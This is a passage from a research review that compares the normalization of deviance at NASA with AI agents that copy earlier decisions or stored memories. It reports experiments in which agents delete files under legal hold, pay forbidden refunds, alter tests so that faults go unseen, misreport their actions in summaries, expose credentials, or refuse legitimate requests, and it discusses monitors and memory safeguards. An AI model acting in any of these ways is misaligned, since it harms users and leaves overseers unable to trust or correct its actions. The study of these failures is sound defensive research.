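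NASA's reviewers were more like the approvers in Gino and Bazerman's experiments, who judged someone else's figures against a written limit, but those experiments have the least trustworthy data. Failing to notice is also a poor explanation for the O-ring reviews, because engineers measured the erosion and presented the numbers at meetings. The reviewers' habit of citing earlier acceptances looks more like justification, which no experiment here has cleanly isolated.

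A few experiments involve groups. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, members were more dishonest if they had been dishonest in the previous period or had held the power to propose how to divide resources. But a group's history can also make its members more honest, as seeing a generous offer did here. Some members may have been less honest throughout, which would also explain why dishonesty in one period predicted dishonesty in the next.

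Organizations also replace their people, whereas the main experiments on gradual dishonesty follow the same person throughout. Those experiments usually last a single session, while the shuttle program ran for decades. A new manager inherits the files and the accepted exceptions but not the predecessor's fading unease. Experimenters could test how much a record of past approvals alone affects behavior by replacing participants halfway through and giving the newcomers only that record.

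## AI agents that follow their own earlier decisions

An AI agent's record is easier to isolate than a person's because it is text that an experimenter can edit. Tian and colleagues edited the records of small models acting as gatekeepers on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, such as to delete a file or pay a refund, and the gatekeeper can carry out each one, skip it or ask the user. Tian and colleagues treat the actions as irreversible, so carrying out a single forbidden request counts as a violation.

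### Two queues that differ in one item

Each gatekeeper works through ten items in order. The seventh is restricted, and the agent should not act on it. The experiment compares two queues that are identical except for the third item. In one queue it is an ordinary item. In the other it is a "look-alike", which carries the same kind of restriction marking as the seventh item, plus a note that someone with authority has lifted the restriction. Acting on the look-alike is correct. The precedent effect is the difference in violation rates:

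Δ = P(violation at item 7 | look-alike at item 3) − P(violation at item 7 | ordinary item at item 3)

An agent that judged every item by its own status would have an effect of zero.

In one run, a model called Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to clear old export files from a shared drive. The third file had been under a legal hold, which forbids deletion, but its tag showed that the legal department had released it, so the agent was right to delete it. Four files later, the agent also deleted a file whose hold was still active. In the matching run, where the third file was an ordinary one, the same agent asked the user about the held file instead of deleting it.

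Tian and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from nine developers. The safe rate, meaning the share of runs without a violation, fell in all 13, but by very different amounts. These eight cover the range:

| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike | Drop in points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% | 47.5 | 0.0001 |
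| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 29.2 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% | 22.9 | 0.0002 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% | 10.4 | 0.0011 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 99.9% | 94.7% | 5.2 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% | 3.8 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 1.1 | 0.0009 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 0.1225 |

Nemotron's violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs. Qwen3.5-9B may be more worrying for anyone who tests agents before release. It committed one violation in 192 runs after an ordinary item and 45 after a look-alike, so a tester who never put a look-alike in the queue would have passed it.

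Two of the 13 drops, in Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B, are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Seed-OSS-36B committed only four violations in 1,536 runs. Both effects were significant when Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment, although Seed-OSS-36B's drop was then only 0.2 points. The table also shows each model at the sampling setting that produced its largest effect. At the only setting all the models shared, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations in either queue, and the effect in Jais-3-7B was indistinguishable from zero. The result is therefore strong for about ten of the models and marginal for the rest.

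After a refusal, the agent may still release a restricted item if the cloud model repeats the request. Tian and colleagues sent the same request ten times, each time in a new session. With a look-alike in the queue, Nemotron released the restricted item at least once in about 75% of cases, compared with 18% without one. If each request had an independent 53% chance of releasing the item, the 75% figure would have been above 99.9%. The lower observed rate suggests that the agent releases some items almost every time and others hardly ever.

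### What the agent carries over

The comparison between queues doesn't show whether the agent is following its own earlier decision or is confused by the look-alike's text, which says that Legal has released a hold. To separate these explanations, Tian and colleagues kept the look-alike and its note but replaced the agent's release with a skip, as if it had left the file alone. They then ran the agent again from the restricted item. Because only the earlier decision changes, this is almost exactly the test for a precedent that historians can't run on NASA.

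In all seven models in the main swap test, changing the earlier action to a skip made a later skip more likely, and changing it to a question to the user made another question more likely. The effect was much stronger when the two items resembled each other. The same edit to an ordinary item moved the skip rate only about a fifth as much, so the agents weren't just repeating whatever they had done before.

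A precedent can also have a stronger effect the more closely it resembles the forbidden action. Qwen3.5-4B never approved a forbidden refund of $2,400 without a precedent, but it did so in 14% of runs after approving an authorized refund of $210 and in 56% after approving one of $2,150. This looks like a moving baseline, in which each approval raises the amount the model treats as acceptable. If so, an approved refund of $8,000 should lead to at least as many violations as a smaller one. That was true for two Qwen models, but Nemotron's violation rate fell from 67% after a $3,000 refund to 40% after an $8,000 one, and the rate for a related model, Nemotron-Cascade-2, fell from 38% to 6%. These two models seem to respond to how similar the refunds are, rather than to a raised limit.

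Tian and colleagues also wrote each item's true status next to it. This removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested and, where they compared the two, more than restating the rule did. The result shows that the agent can follow the restriction when it is given the item's status, but after a precedent it fails to work out the status itself. Supplying the status isn't a practical remedy, because a system that already had it could block the action without consulting the agent.

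When Tian and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked wrote ALLOWED before releasing the restricted item, which suggests they did not recognize that they were breaking a rule. Some closing summaries contained the same mistake. After deleting a file still on hold, granite-4.2-8B reported "No legal hold conflicts encountered". A Qwen model wrote in its summary that a manager had approved two refunds, when the manager had approved only the first.

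The verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that releases the look-alike has presumably just written ALLOWED beside it, and could copy that word along with the action. In at least one exceptional run, Nemotron gave the verdict VIOLATION, paid the refund anyway, and wrote in its summary that a manager had approved it. The summary came after the payment, so it can't have been the reason for the payment.

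The swap is better evidence that the agent copies its earlier action. When that action was a skip, the later violation became less likely, even though the look-alike's note was still in place. An agent looking for an excuse to act would have found one in the note whether or not it had acted on the look-alike. In the three Qwen models where Tian and colleagues measured the probability of the forbidden action directly, the swap removed roughly all of the rise.

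### Copying outside rule-following

Other experiments found the same habit in tasks with no rule to break. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, or how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its context. While writing a reply, models drew heavily on the corresponding position in their previous replies, as if using them as a template. Across eight tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, the model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 68.9 when the software periodically cleared most of it. The attention pattern alone doesn't prove copying, but since the model did better with less history, something in that history was probably unhelpful.

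Models also repeat earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models got hard multiple-choice questions wrong, more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models, including larger ones, did on the next step.

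With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This matters for interpreting Tian and colleagues' experiment, which ran mostly with reasoning switched off.

Their smaller set of tests with reasoning on suggests that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the repeated-request test, Nemotron released the restricted item at least once in 42% of cases after a look-alike, down from about 75% with reasoning off but still well above the 15% without a look-alike. Tian and colleagues also used a simulated customer service desk at a phone company, where a written rule forbade lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. With reasoning on, Nemotron broke that rule in 18 of 384 runs after an ordinary permitted change, and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting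 a similar suspension.

The effect also appeared in the phone company test, where the rule was explicit. In the main experiment, the instructions never stated the restriction and an agent had to infer from a tag that it shouldn't delete a file, so one could argue that there was no fixed standard to violate. But most of the models respected the restriction almost every time when no look-alike came first. The comparison in the phone company test is less well matched, because the ordinary change was of a different kind, turning on roaming for another line.

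### Training on both cases

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues trained agents on queues that contain both a restricted item and a similar item that had been released, in either order. They trained the other models to reproduce the decisions of a "teacher" model, Qwen3.8-27B, which the precedent hardly affected. Each queue also had a mirror version in which the restricted item was permitted. An agent can't do well on this mixture by refusing everything with a warning tag or by repeating its last decision about a similar item, so it has to check whether each item is permitted.

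On new examples of the same three kinds of task, all eleven trained models were safe in at least 99.9% of runs after a look-alike. They also released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so training had not simply made them release less. When Tian and colleagues broke the pairing by leaving the released look-alikes out of the training queues, granite-4.2-8B was safe in only 42% of runs, compared with 82% before any training.

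The remedy didn't always carry over to unfamiliar work. On two kinds of task left out of the training, it removed nearly all of the effect in most models, but only about 9% in Nemotron-Cascade-2. That model may have learned something specific to files, refunds and software packages instead of a general habit of checking.

Another fix was to have the same model judge each release again without seeing the history, much like bringing in an outsider who wasn't there for the earlier approvals. This removed the effect in six of seven models, but it added a second decision to every release and made the agents ask the user more often. Telling the agents to check each item's status worked in one test but not in another.

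It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest AI systems. The 13 models tested have between 2.5 and 36 billion weights, and the seven largest ran in compressed form. The queues were artificial, and two AI models, rather than people, checked which items were restricted. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, was also among the 13 tested. The effect also depends on the task. In a test with timesheets, four of seven models showed it clearly, but none did when the job was to send out contracts for signature.

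### Goal drift and borrowed records

An agent can also lose track of its whole assignment, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's main goal was to invest in companies with low emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a while before returning to that goal. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted from the main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted, even after 64 rounds of trading.

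The agent might drift because its instructions lose influence as more text follows them, or because it copies the many profit-seeking decisions in its context. To test the first explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with the same amount of text, made by repeating one short passage, and most of the drift disappeared. To test the second, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with gibberish, and drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. But an agent that copies gibberish can't place trades, so it scores as having drifted completely even though it hasn't adopted another goal. Most of the correlations between this test's results and the original drift were also not statistically significant, and they call the result only suggestive.

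Copying its earlier decisions can also keep an agent working toward its original goal. When the goal never changed, these agents resisted pressure fairly well if their instructions were firm, and Arike and colleagues think this was partly because the agents repeated their first responses.

Newer models drift less when they run a task from the start. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation, but the goal was profit and the messages urged the agent to care about emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to its goal. The newer models then took over partway through a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. This setup is close to an experiment missing from the research on human dishonesty, in which a newcomer receives the record of past decisions without having taken part in them.

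Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting from the moment they took over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a 32-round temporary goal.

Some of this drift may come from the portfolio the agents inherited more than from any goal they adopted. In the harder version, the agents mostly put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. GPT-5-mini also had trouble when the instructions didn't say that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. In the version with pressure from messages, every agent that took over continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have given different results.

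Menon and colleagues got milder results in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while events pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. If the models were inclined to favor the sickest patients, recovery should have been harder here than in the simulated stock market. It was probably easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which is also the explanation Menon and colleagues prefer. An agent that can easily tell which action is right may rely less on its predecessor's example.

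*History Anchors* (2026) also tested models on actions that were easy to judge. Rodríguez Salgado showed 17 models a history of three harmful decisions, then offered two safe and two harmful ways to continue. In one scenario, the agent has bought a leaked exam and studied from it, and must decide whether to tell the instructor. Under neutral instructions, four of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time never chose a harmful option in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios, but this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options.

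Pressure to stay consistent with earlier decisions reversed most of the good results, but it had little effect when those decisions were safe. These models could evidently recognize the harmful course and leave it, but whether they did depended on how they were instructed to treat their earlier decisions.

### Refusing in words, then acting

An early skip protected agents in Tian and colleagues' experiment, but an early refusal doesn't always do the same, which suggests that agents don't simply copy their past. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected in writing, but four of those six then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then wrote code to remove the record.

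This is a pilot study, with a single run per model on that task. Yu and colleagues also counted any use of a tool as a failure, so an agent that refused and then only opened the file would score the same as one that tried to delete the record. Even after a refusal, the software kept the agent going for up to ten turns, which may have encouraged it to find something to do. Yu and colleagues call the behavior "safety drift" and describe a gradual erosion, but a few turns in one run aren't enough to tell whether the refusal lost its hold over the agent's actions or never controlled them.

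In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence for the second possibility. They studied cases in which three open-weight models correctly labeled an action BLOCK but still gave it a higher probability than the alternatives. A simple statistical test could detect the relevant information in the models' internal activity as they chose an action, so they had not lost it. When Chen and colleagues altered that activity to push the verdict strongly toward BLOCK, the change affected the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as a change aimed at the action itself.

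*Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a similar effect in a number puzzle. Even after correctly marking a draft solution as wrong, some models did much worse than if they had never seen it, while others largely recovered.

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied reached the right verdict but preferred the wrong action, while Tian and colleagues' agents mostly got the verdict wrong too. Supplying an item's status helps correct an agent that has misjudged it, but may do little for one whose judgment doesn't govern its actions. An ALLOWED verdict also doesn't prove why an agent acted, because the verdict and the action may both come from the same precedent without either causing the other.

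### A precedent without a deviation

Each time NASA accepted a damaged O-ring, it departed from its original standard, whereas the rule permits the look-alike's release. A closer human comparison is a clerk who pays one refund with a manager's signature and then pays a similar one without checking for a signature. Most people would call that carelessness, and it could happen in an office where everyone still took the rule seriously.

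The process also differs from the one Barkett and colleagues describe, in which a practice becomes normal "through repeated non-disaster". Tian and colleagues' agents didn't need repetition, since one look-alike produced almost as many violations as four did. They also didn't need a lack of disaster, since the queue didn't show whether any deletion had caused harm. The agents needed no time to get used to anything, either. Removing the look-alike's entry from the record removed much of the tendency to violate in some models and part of it in others, whereas removing one review from NASA's files could not have restored the standards of 1977.

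The two cases do share a reliance on earlier decisions. In February 1985, Thiokol and NASA justified the next launch by citing an earlier review, and gave less attention to what was new about the latest damage. The agents likewise match an item to one they have already released and don't check how it differs. In both cases, an auditor could have trouble finding the first improper decision, because NASA's reviewers had followed their procedures and the agent's earlier deletion was right.

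If copying is the whole explanation, mistaken exceptions should spread about as easily as correct ones. Tian and colleagues tested only correct precedents, in small models, while Rodríguez Salgado tested only harmful ones, mostly in larger models. The strongest of those larger models ignored the harmful history unless they were pressed to be consistent. They may have been better at judging each case, or harmful precedents may be easier to reject because they look wrong. Testing the same agents with both kinds of precedent would help to tell these explanations apart.

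Normalization in Vaughan's sense also involves a shared belief that the practice is acceptable. The closest parallel among AI agents comes from a group setting. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty found that 13.7% of cheating agents called cheating normal after a teammate had said so, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. But the agents may just have been repeating a phrase from their context.

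For a single agent, the precedent normally disappears with the context when the session ends. It can last longer if the agent saves its closing summary, which may include a claim that there were no legal hold conflicts, as granite-4.2-8B's did.

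## AI agents whose memory builds up over many tasks

An AI office assistant with persistent memory may answer thousands of emails for hundreds of people, looking up old emails for each new reply. Researchers have only recently begun to test how this affects the assistant over time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Ahmad Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed a test for such threats that involves no attacker.

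### Separating memory from everything else

A rising count of violations does not by itself show that memory is making an agent worse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001, and counted their violations over time. The count rose for agents with memory, but it also rose for an agent with none. Enron was heading for collapse, so its emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. A running total also can never fall, so almost any agent looks worse over time.

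The researchers therefore kept the test emails fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions from a stream of emails, saved the resulting memory as a snapshot, and had the agent answer 40 test emails. Then they reset the agent, replayed 400 interactions, and tested it on the same 40 emails. The agent could read the snapshot but not add to it, so its test answers never became part of its memory. It also answered every test email with no memory.

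A reply counted as a memory-induced violation only if an AI judge found it unsafe, the matching reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had looked up. For memory design *a* after ℓ interactions, the violation rate is

*q*ₐ(ℓ) = test emails with a memory-induced violation / all test emails.

The emails are the same at every ℓ, so a rise in this rate must come from the memory or from errors in judging.

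### Broad and narrow memories

The team tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. One design keeps everything, one keeps only the latest items, and one searches the whole history for items with a similar meaning. The other five (Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree) combine search with various kinds of summary.

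On the invented streams, memory designs that search broadly reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for short-term memory, which keeps only the latest items, stayed fairly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, but the designs ranked in the same order. Summaries added another danger. In one example, an agent read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, stored this as a range for European staff, and then promised a third employee £20,000.

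These rates are too high to describe ordinary use, partly because Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a harder test set from emails that had already made at least one design fail in a trial run. On randomly chosen emails the rates were lower, though they still rose with memory. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was also too strict. A human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported in a sample.

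Some of the rise may come from the judge's errors. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' own figures, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. They argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and so can't create an upward trend, but that isn't true if false alarms also become more common as memory grows.

In a separate test on coding agents, the team planted unique fake credentials in the agents' files so that it could use a text search, rather than a judge, to check whether an agent had exposed one. Each of the 20 tasks involved a note the agent had written earlier about a routine job, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note could expose a credential. The team surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless conversations with developers.

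Exposures increased with the amount of this text in all seven combinations of model and platform, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and no agent flagged the problem. The numbers are small. GPT-5.4 leveled off at two of 20 tasks (10%) on one platform and reached six of 20 (30%) on the other.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A long memory may weaken the effect of safety instructions. Or constant talk of settings and services may make credentials look routine, which they call "context normalization". Their results can't be used to separate the two because the experiment used only one kind of filler. Testing conversations of the same length about gardening would help, since these should weaken the effect of the instructions without making credentials look routine.

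### A waiver approved again

At the fictional registrar's office, a student reported an A- in CS-401, then asked the agent to confirm that a waiver was fully approved and to update the records. The agent looked up an old message stating that the waiver was approved and active, then replied that the waiver was "FULLY APPROVED" and that it had updated the records. The agent was right about the past decision, but it presented it as new without checking the record or its own authority.

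This resembles the O-ring reviews that relied on an earlier acceptance, but it is weak evidence that memory caused the violation, because the agent was apparently willing to approve the waiver without any precedent. In their check of the judge, Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe what seems to be the same request. The agent without memory also confirmed the waiver and claimed to have updated the records, but the judge had missed this.

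Another reply about a waiver shows the influence of memory more clearly. The agent added a course section, a class time and a July 20 registration deadline, all copied from a stored message. In a third case, a student asked whether everything was in order for graduation in May. The agent promised official confirmation within two business days, repeating a message that had approved a graduation in December.

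### Accumulated content or a chain of exceptions

If these agents were normalizing deviance, the order of events should matter, because they should make a large exception more readily after a medium one than after none. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this by shuffling past interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The rise in violations mostly persisted after both shuffles. MemTree, which stores items in a tree of summaries, was an exception, with much lower violation rates after the individual shuffle.

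The result suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than the sequence in which it arrived. A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose that each stored item has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being one that would mislead the agent on a given email. The chance that the memory contains at least one such item is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^ℓ,

or about 4% after 200 items and 33% after 2,000. The risk grows although no exception has influenced another. An agent that keeps only its latest 100 items stays at about 2%, which would explain why short-term memory produced a flat line.

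However, shuffling doesn't rule out precedents, because a shuffled memory still contains every earlier approval and the agent can copy any of them. The experiment also couldn't show a chain forming among the test answers, because the agent never saved them.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested for a chain more directly in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. One model read an organization's messages and kept a memory of who may do what. A second model saw only that memory and decided whether to carry out a request, such as a purchase or a trade. For three rounds, the researchers added the second model's decisions to the messages the first model read. In a comparison run, they added neutral messages equally often instead.

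The memory-keeping model mistakenly treated the log as a source of authority, creating 171 permissions based only on the log, against 4 in the comparison run. Yet unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of legitimate requests carried out ended 14.3 points lower than in the comparison. Feeding the system its own decisions mainly made it refuse work it should have done. Three rounds may be too few to show a slow effect, but the results so far give little support to the idea that each exception leads to the next.

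### From one request to a standing rule

Memory produced false permissions more easily when the misleading text came from elsewhere in the organization. In one of Cerruti and colleagues' cases, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record can't change what the buyer is allowed to order, but the memory-keeping model adds refreshments to the permission, and the acting model orders them.

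When the memory contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. When the team substituted an accurate memory, the acting model took the unauthorized action in 1 of 390 trials. The second figure is low partly because the team had selected acting models that obeyed accurate memories perfectly in a preliminary test. Still, only the memory differed between the two runs, so it must have caused the difference in results.

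When the model read the full history at once and stored its memory as structured records, the system carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests. That rose to 27.7% when the model updated the records after each batch of messages. Each update starts from the previous version of the memory rather than the original messages, so errors tend to persist.

This partly resembles a moving baseline, but the model is miscopying a rule, not knowingly accepting a departure from it. False permissions also did not increase steadily with repetition. In one set of procurement histories, they appeared for 0.5% of unauthorized requests when no message restated an outdated permission, 17.5% when messages restated it twice, and 13.4% when they did so four times.

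A single conversation can be enough to turn an exception into a rule in an agent's memory. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

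The team then gave these notes to agents in new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In one, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of trials. With the notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of trials and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. Notes from coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as they affected coding tasks.

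Liang and colleagues found that agents make errors both in writing notes and in reading them. In a writing error, the note is too broad because it leaves out the situation in which the user gave permission. In a reading error, the agent applies a properly limited note too widely. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. But full transcripts of the original conversation, which left nothing out, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%.

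Although one session was enough, repetition strengthened the effect in another experiment. Agents correctly repaired outdated software tests and kept notes on how they had done it. They then faced correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. In 3% of trials without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 54% after one earlier repair session and 82% after ten.

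This is closer to normalization than the shuffled emails are, because a longer record of acceptable changes made an unacceptable one more likely. But the earlier repairs were all correct, so they set precedents without being deviations themselves, like the released look-alikes in Tian and colleagues' single-session experiment.

More capable models were not consistently safer. On a set of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, notes from the repair sessions raised cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%. Cheating by Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 18% to 19%. But Fable 5's notes made it too strict when judging arguments. After users had complained about feedback that missed errors, the notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

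Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out harmful effects and mostly tested models from one family. They also loaded the notes automatically, whereas a working agent might never look up the relevant note.

### Agents that learn from success

Self-evolving agents revise their own memory, tools or instructions to do better next time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such changes "misevolution" when they lead to unintended or harmful results. They tested models that were current in 2025.

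In the study's best-known result, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times and summarized the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests. With the summary in its context, it refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4% before, and produced what the user wanted for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

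The agent had learned these strategies by fixing bugs, not by granting harmful requests, so its memory may not have contained any exceptions to repeat. A context full of advice on completing coding tasks may have made it more likely to complete another, even a harmful one. That would be a serious safety failure, but a different process from the normalization of deviance at NASA.

Other agents repeated behavior that had earned good feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent saves interactions that went well and later looks up similar ones as a guide. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One medical agent, whose earlier patients had liked being reassured, suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmed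 the interests of users or companies in more than 60% of cases on average when given these histories, and in none without them.

Because the team wrote the histories, these cases show what such a memory can do, not how often one develops. In a simulation of 100 customer service exchanges, however, the agent built up its own memory. Its behavior was stable at first. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. Afterward, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and at round 60 its behavior suddenly became unsafe.

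This experiment looks more like normalization of deviance than the others do. The agent made an exception, the result seemed good, and the exception became a practice. But the change was abrupt, without the small steps of the O-ring reviews, and a high rating is a reward rather than just an absence of harm. The agent may have learned what its users rewarded without coming to regard bad refunds as acceptable. Shao and colleagues found a more gradual decline when models changed their weights by retraining themselves.

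Selecting which memories to keep could make matters worse by discarding warnings. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents that keep memories based on usefulness will gradually lose the ones about safety, since refusing a task rarely counts as completing it. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that removing an evolved memory substantially reduced unsafe answers, although the researchers had constructed that memory themselves.

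An agent can also repeat an old decision by reusing a tool it saved. An agent studied by Shao and colleagues wrote a program to remove personal details from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients.

### SEABench and the search for failures

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records on 48 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, the agent first works on five ordinary tasks and may revise itself after feedback. The researchers then freeze the agent, give it five tasks that it can complete safely, and compare it with an agent that never revised itself. To separate the effect of memory from that of other changes, they let each agent revise only its memory, only its standing instructions or only its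 tools.

The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which are much newer than those in Shao and colleagues' study, though all three developers have since released newer ones. Agents that revised themselves completed 47% of the later tasks, compared with 36% for unchanged agents, but they failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. Agents that could change only their memory failed 89 of 240 tests, compared with 93 for those that could change only their instructions and 134 for those that could change only their tools.

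The unchanged agents scored perfectly because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. The team kept tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely, then reworded them to find versions on which only the revised agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the revised agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). This eight-point gap is a fairer comparison, but it still comes from a search for failures and doesn't predict how often the agents would fail in ordinary use.

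In one sequence, a note in an agent's memory recorded a standing plan for a colleague to take over work while the user was offline at the end of a quarter. When a later request cited this plan, the agent drew up a template for the colleague to close out a vendor's contract, even though it also listed safeguards that should have prevented this. The note wasn't the only influence, since the request described the colleague's authority as already established. Das and colleagues attribute failures to the whole process of self-revision, not to a particular note. To isolate one note's effect, they would have to remove it and run the agent again.

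Some widely quoted estimates come from simulations rather than from running agents. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows and projects that the success rate of groups of agents falls from 87.3% to 50.6% once their behavior has drifted. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents behave. In the simulation, long-term memory makes agents more stable, whereas Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured more violations as memory grew. Both results could be true, because Rath mostly scores consistency, and an agent can be consistently unsafe.

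### Memory design as a safeguard

A memory-induced violation requires the agent to retrieve something misleading, so software could screen what the agent retrieves before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% of violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar stream. Going by its published scores, however, only about half of its alarms were correct in the medical stream, and about 40% in the registrar stream. The team also scored the monitor against the AI judge's labels, which were often wrong.

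Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose removing flagged items or answering without memory, but they didn't measure whether either reduces violations. *MemRiskBench* (2026) tested only five small models, but found that a standard filter on retrieved items did worse than no filter.

Limiting memory to recent events has better support, since agents with short-term memory had low and fairly flat violation rates. But an agent with limited memory can forget a restriction as easily as a bad precedent. Cerruti and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Agents should probably keep restrictions in memory even when they discard old conversations.

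Giving an agent the original conversation instead of its own notes also helps in some tasks. In Liang and colleagues' trials, Sonnet 5 hid faults less than 1% of the time when it had full transcripts of the test repairs, compared with 82% when it used its own notes. But when Sonnet 4.6 had to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time whether it had transcripts or notes.

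A simpler remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. This raised the refusal rate in Shao and colleagues' coding experiment from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Das and colleagues instead monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked better for changes to memory than for changes to tools, where the fault may lie in code that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

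For approvals, Cerruti and colleagues measured both the unauthorized actions that a safeguard prevents and the legitimate ones that it blocks:

| Safeguard | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a permission only if every source it cites had authority to grant it | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Log each change and let ordinary software work out the current permissions | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
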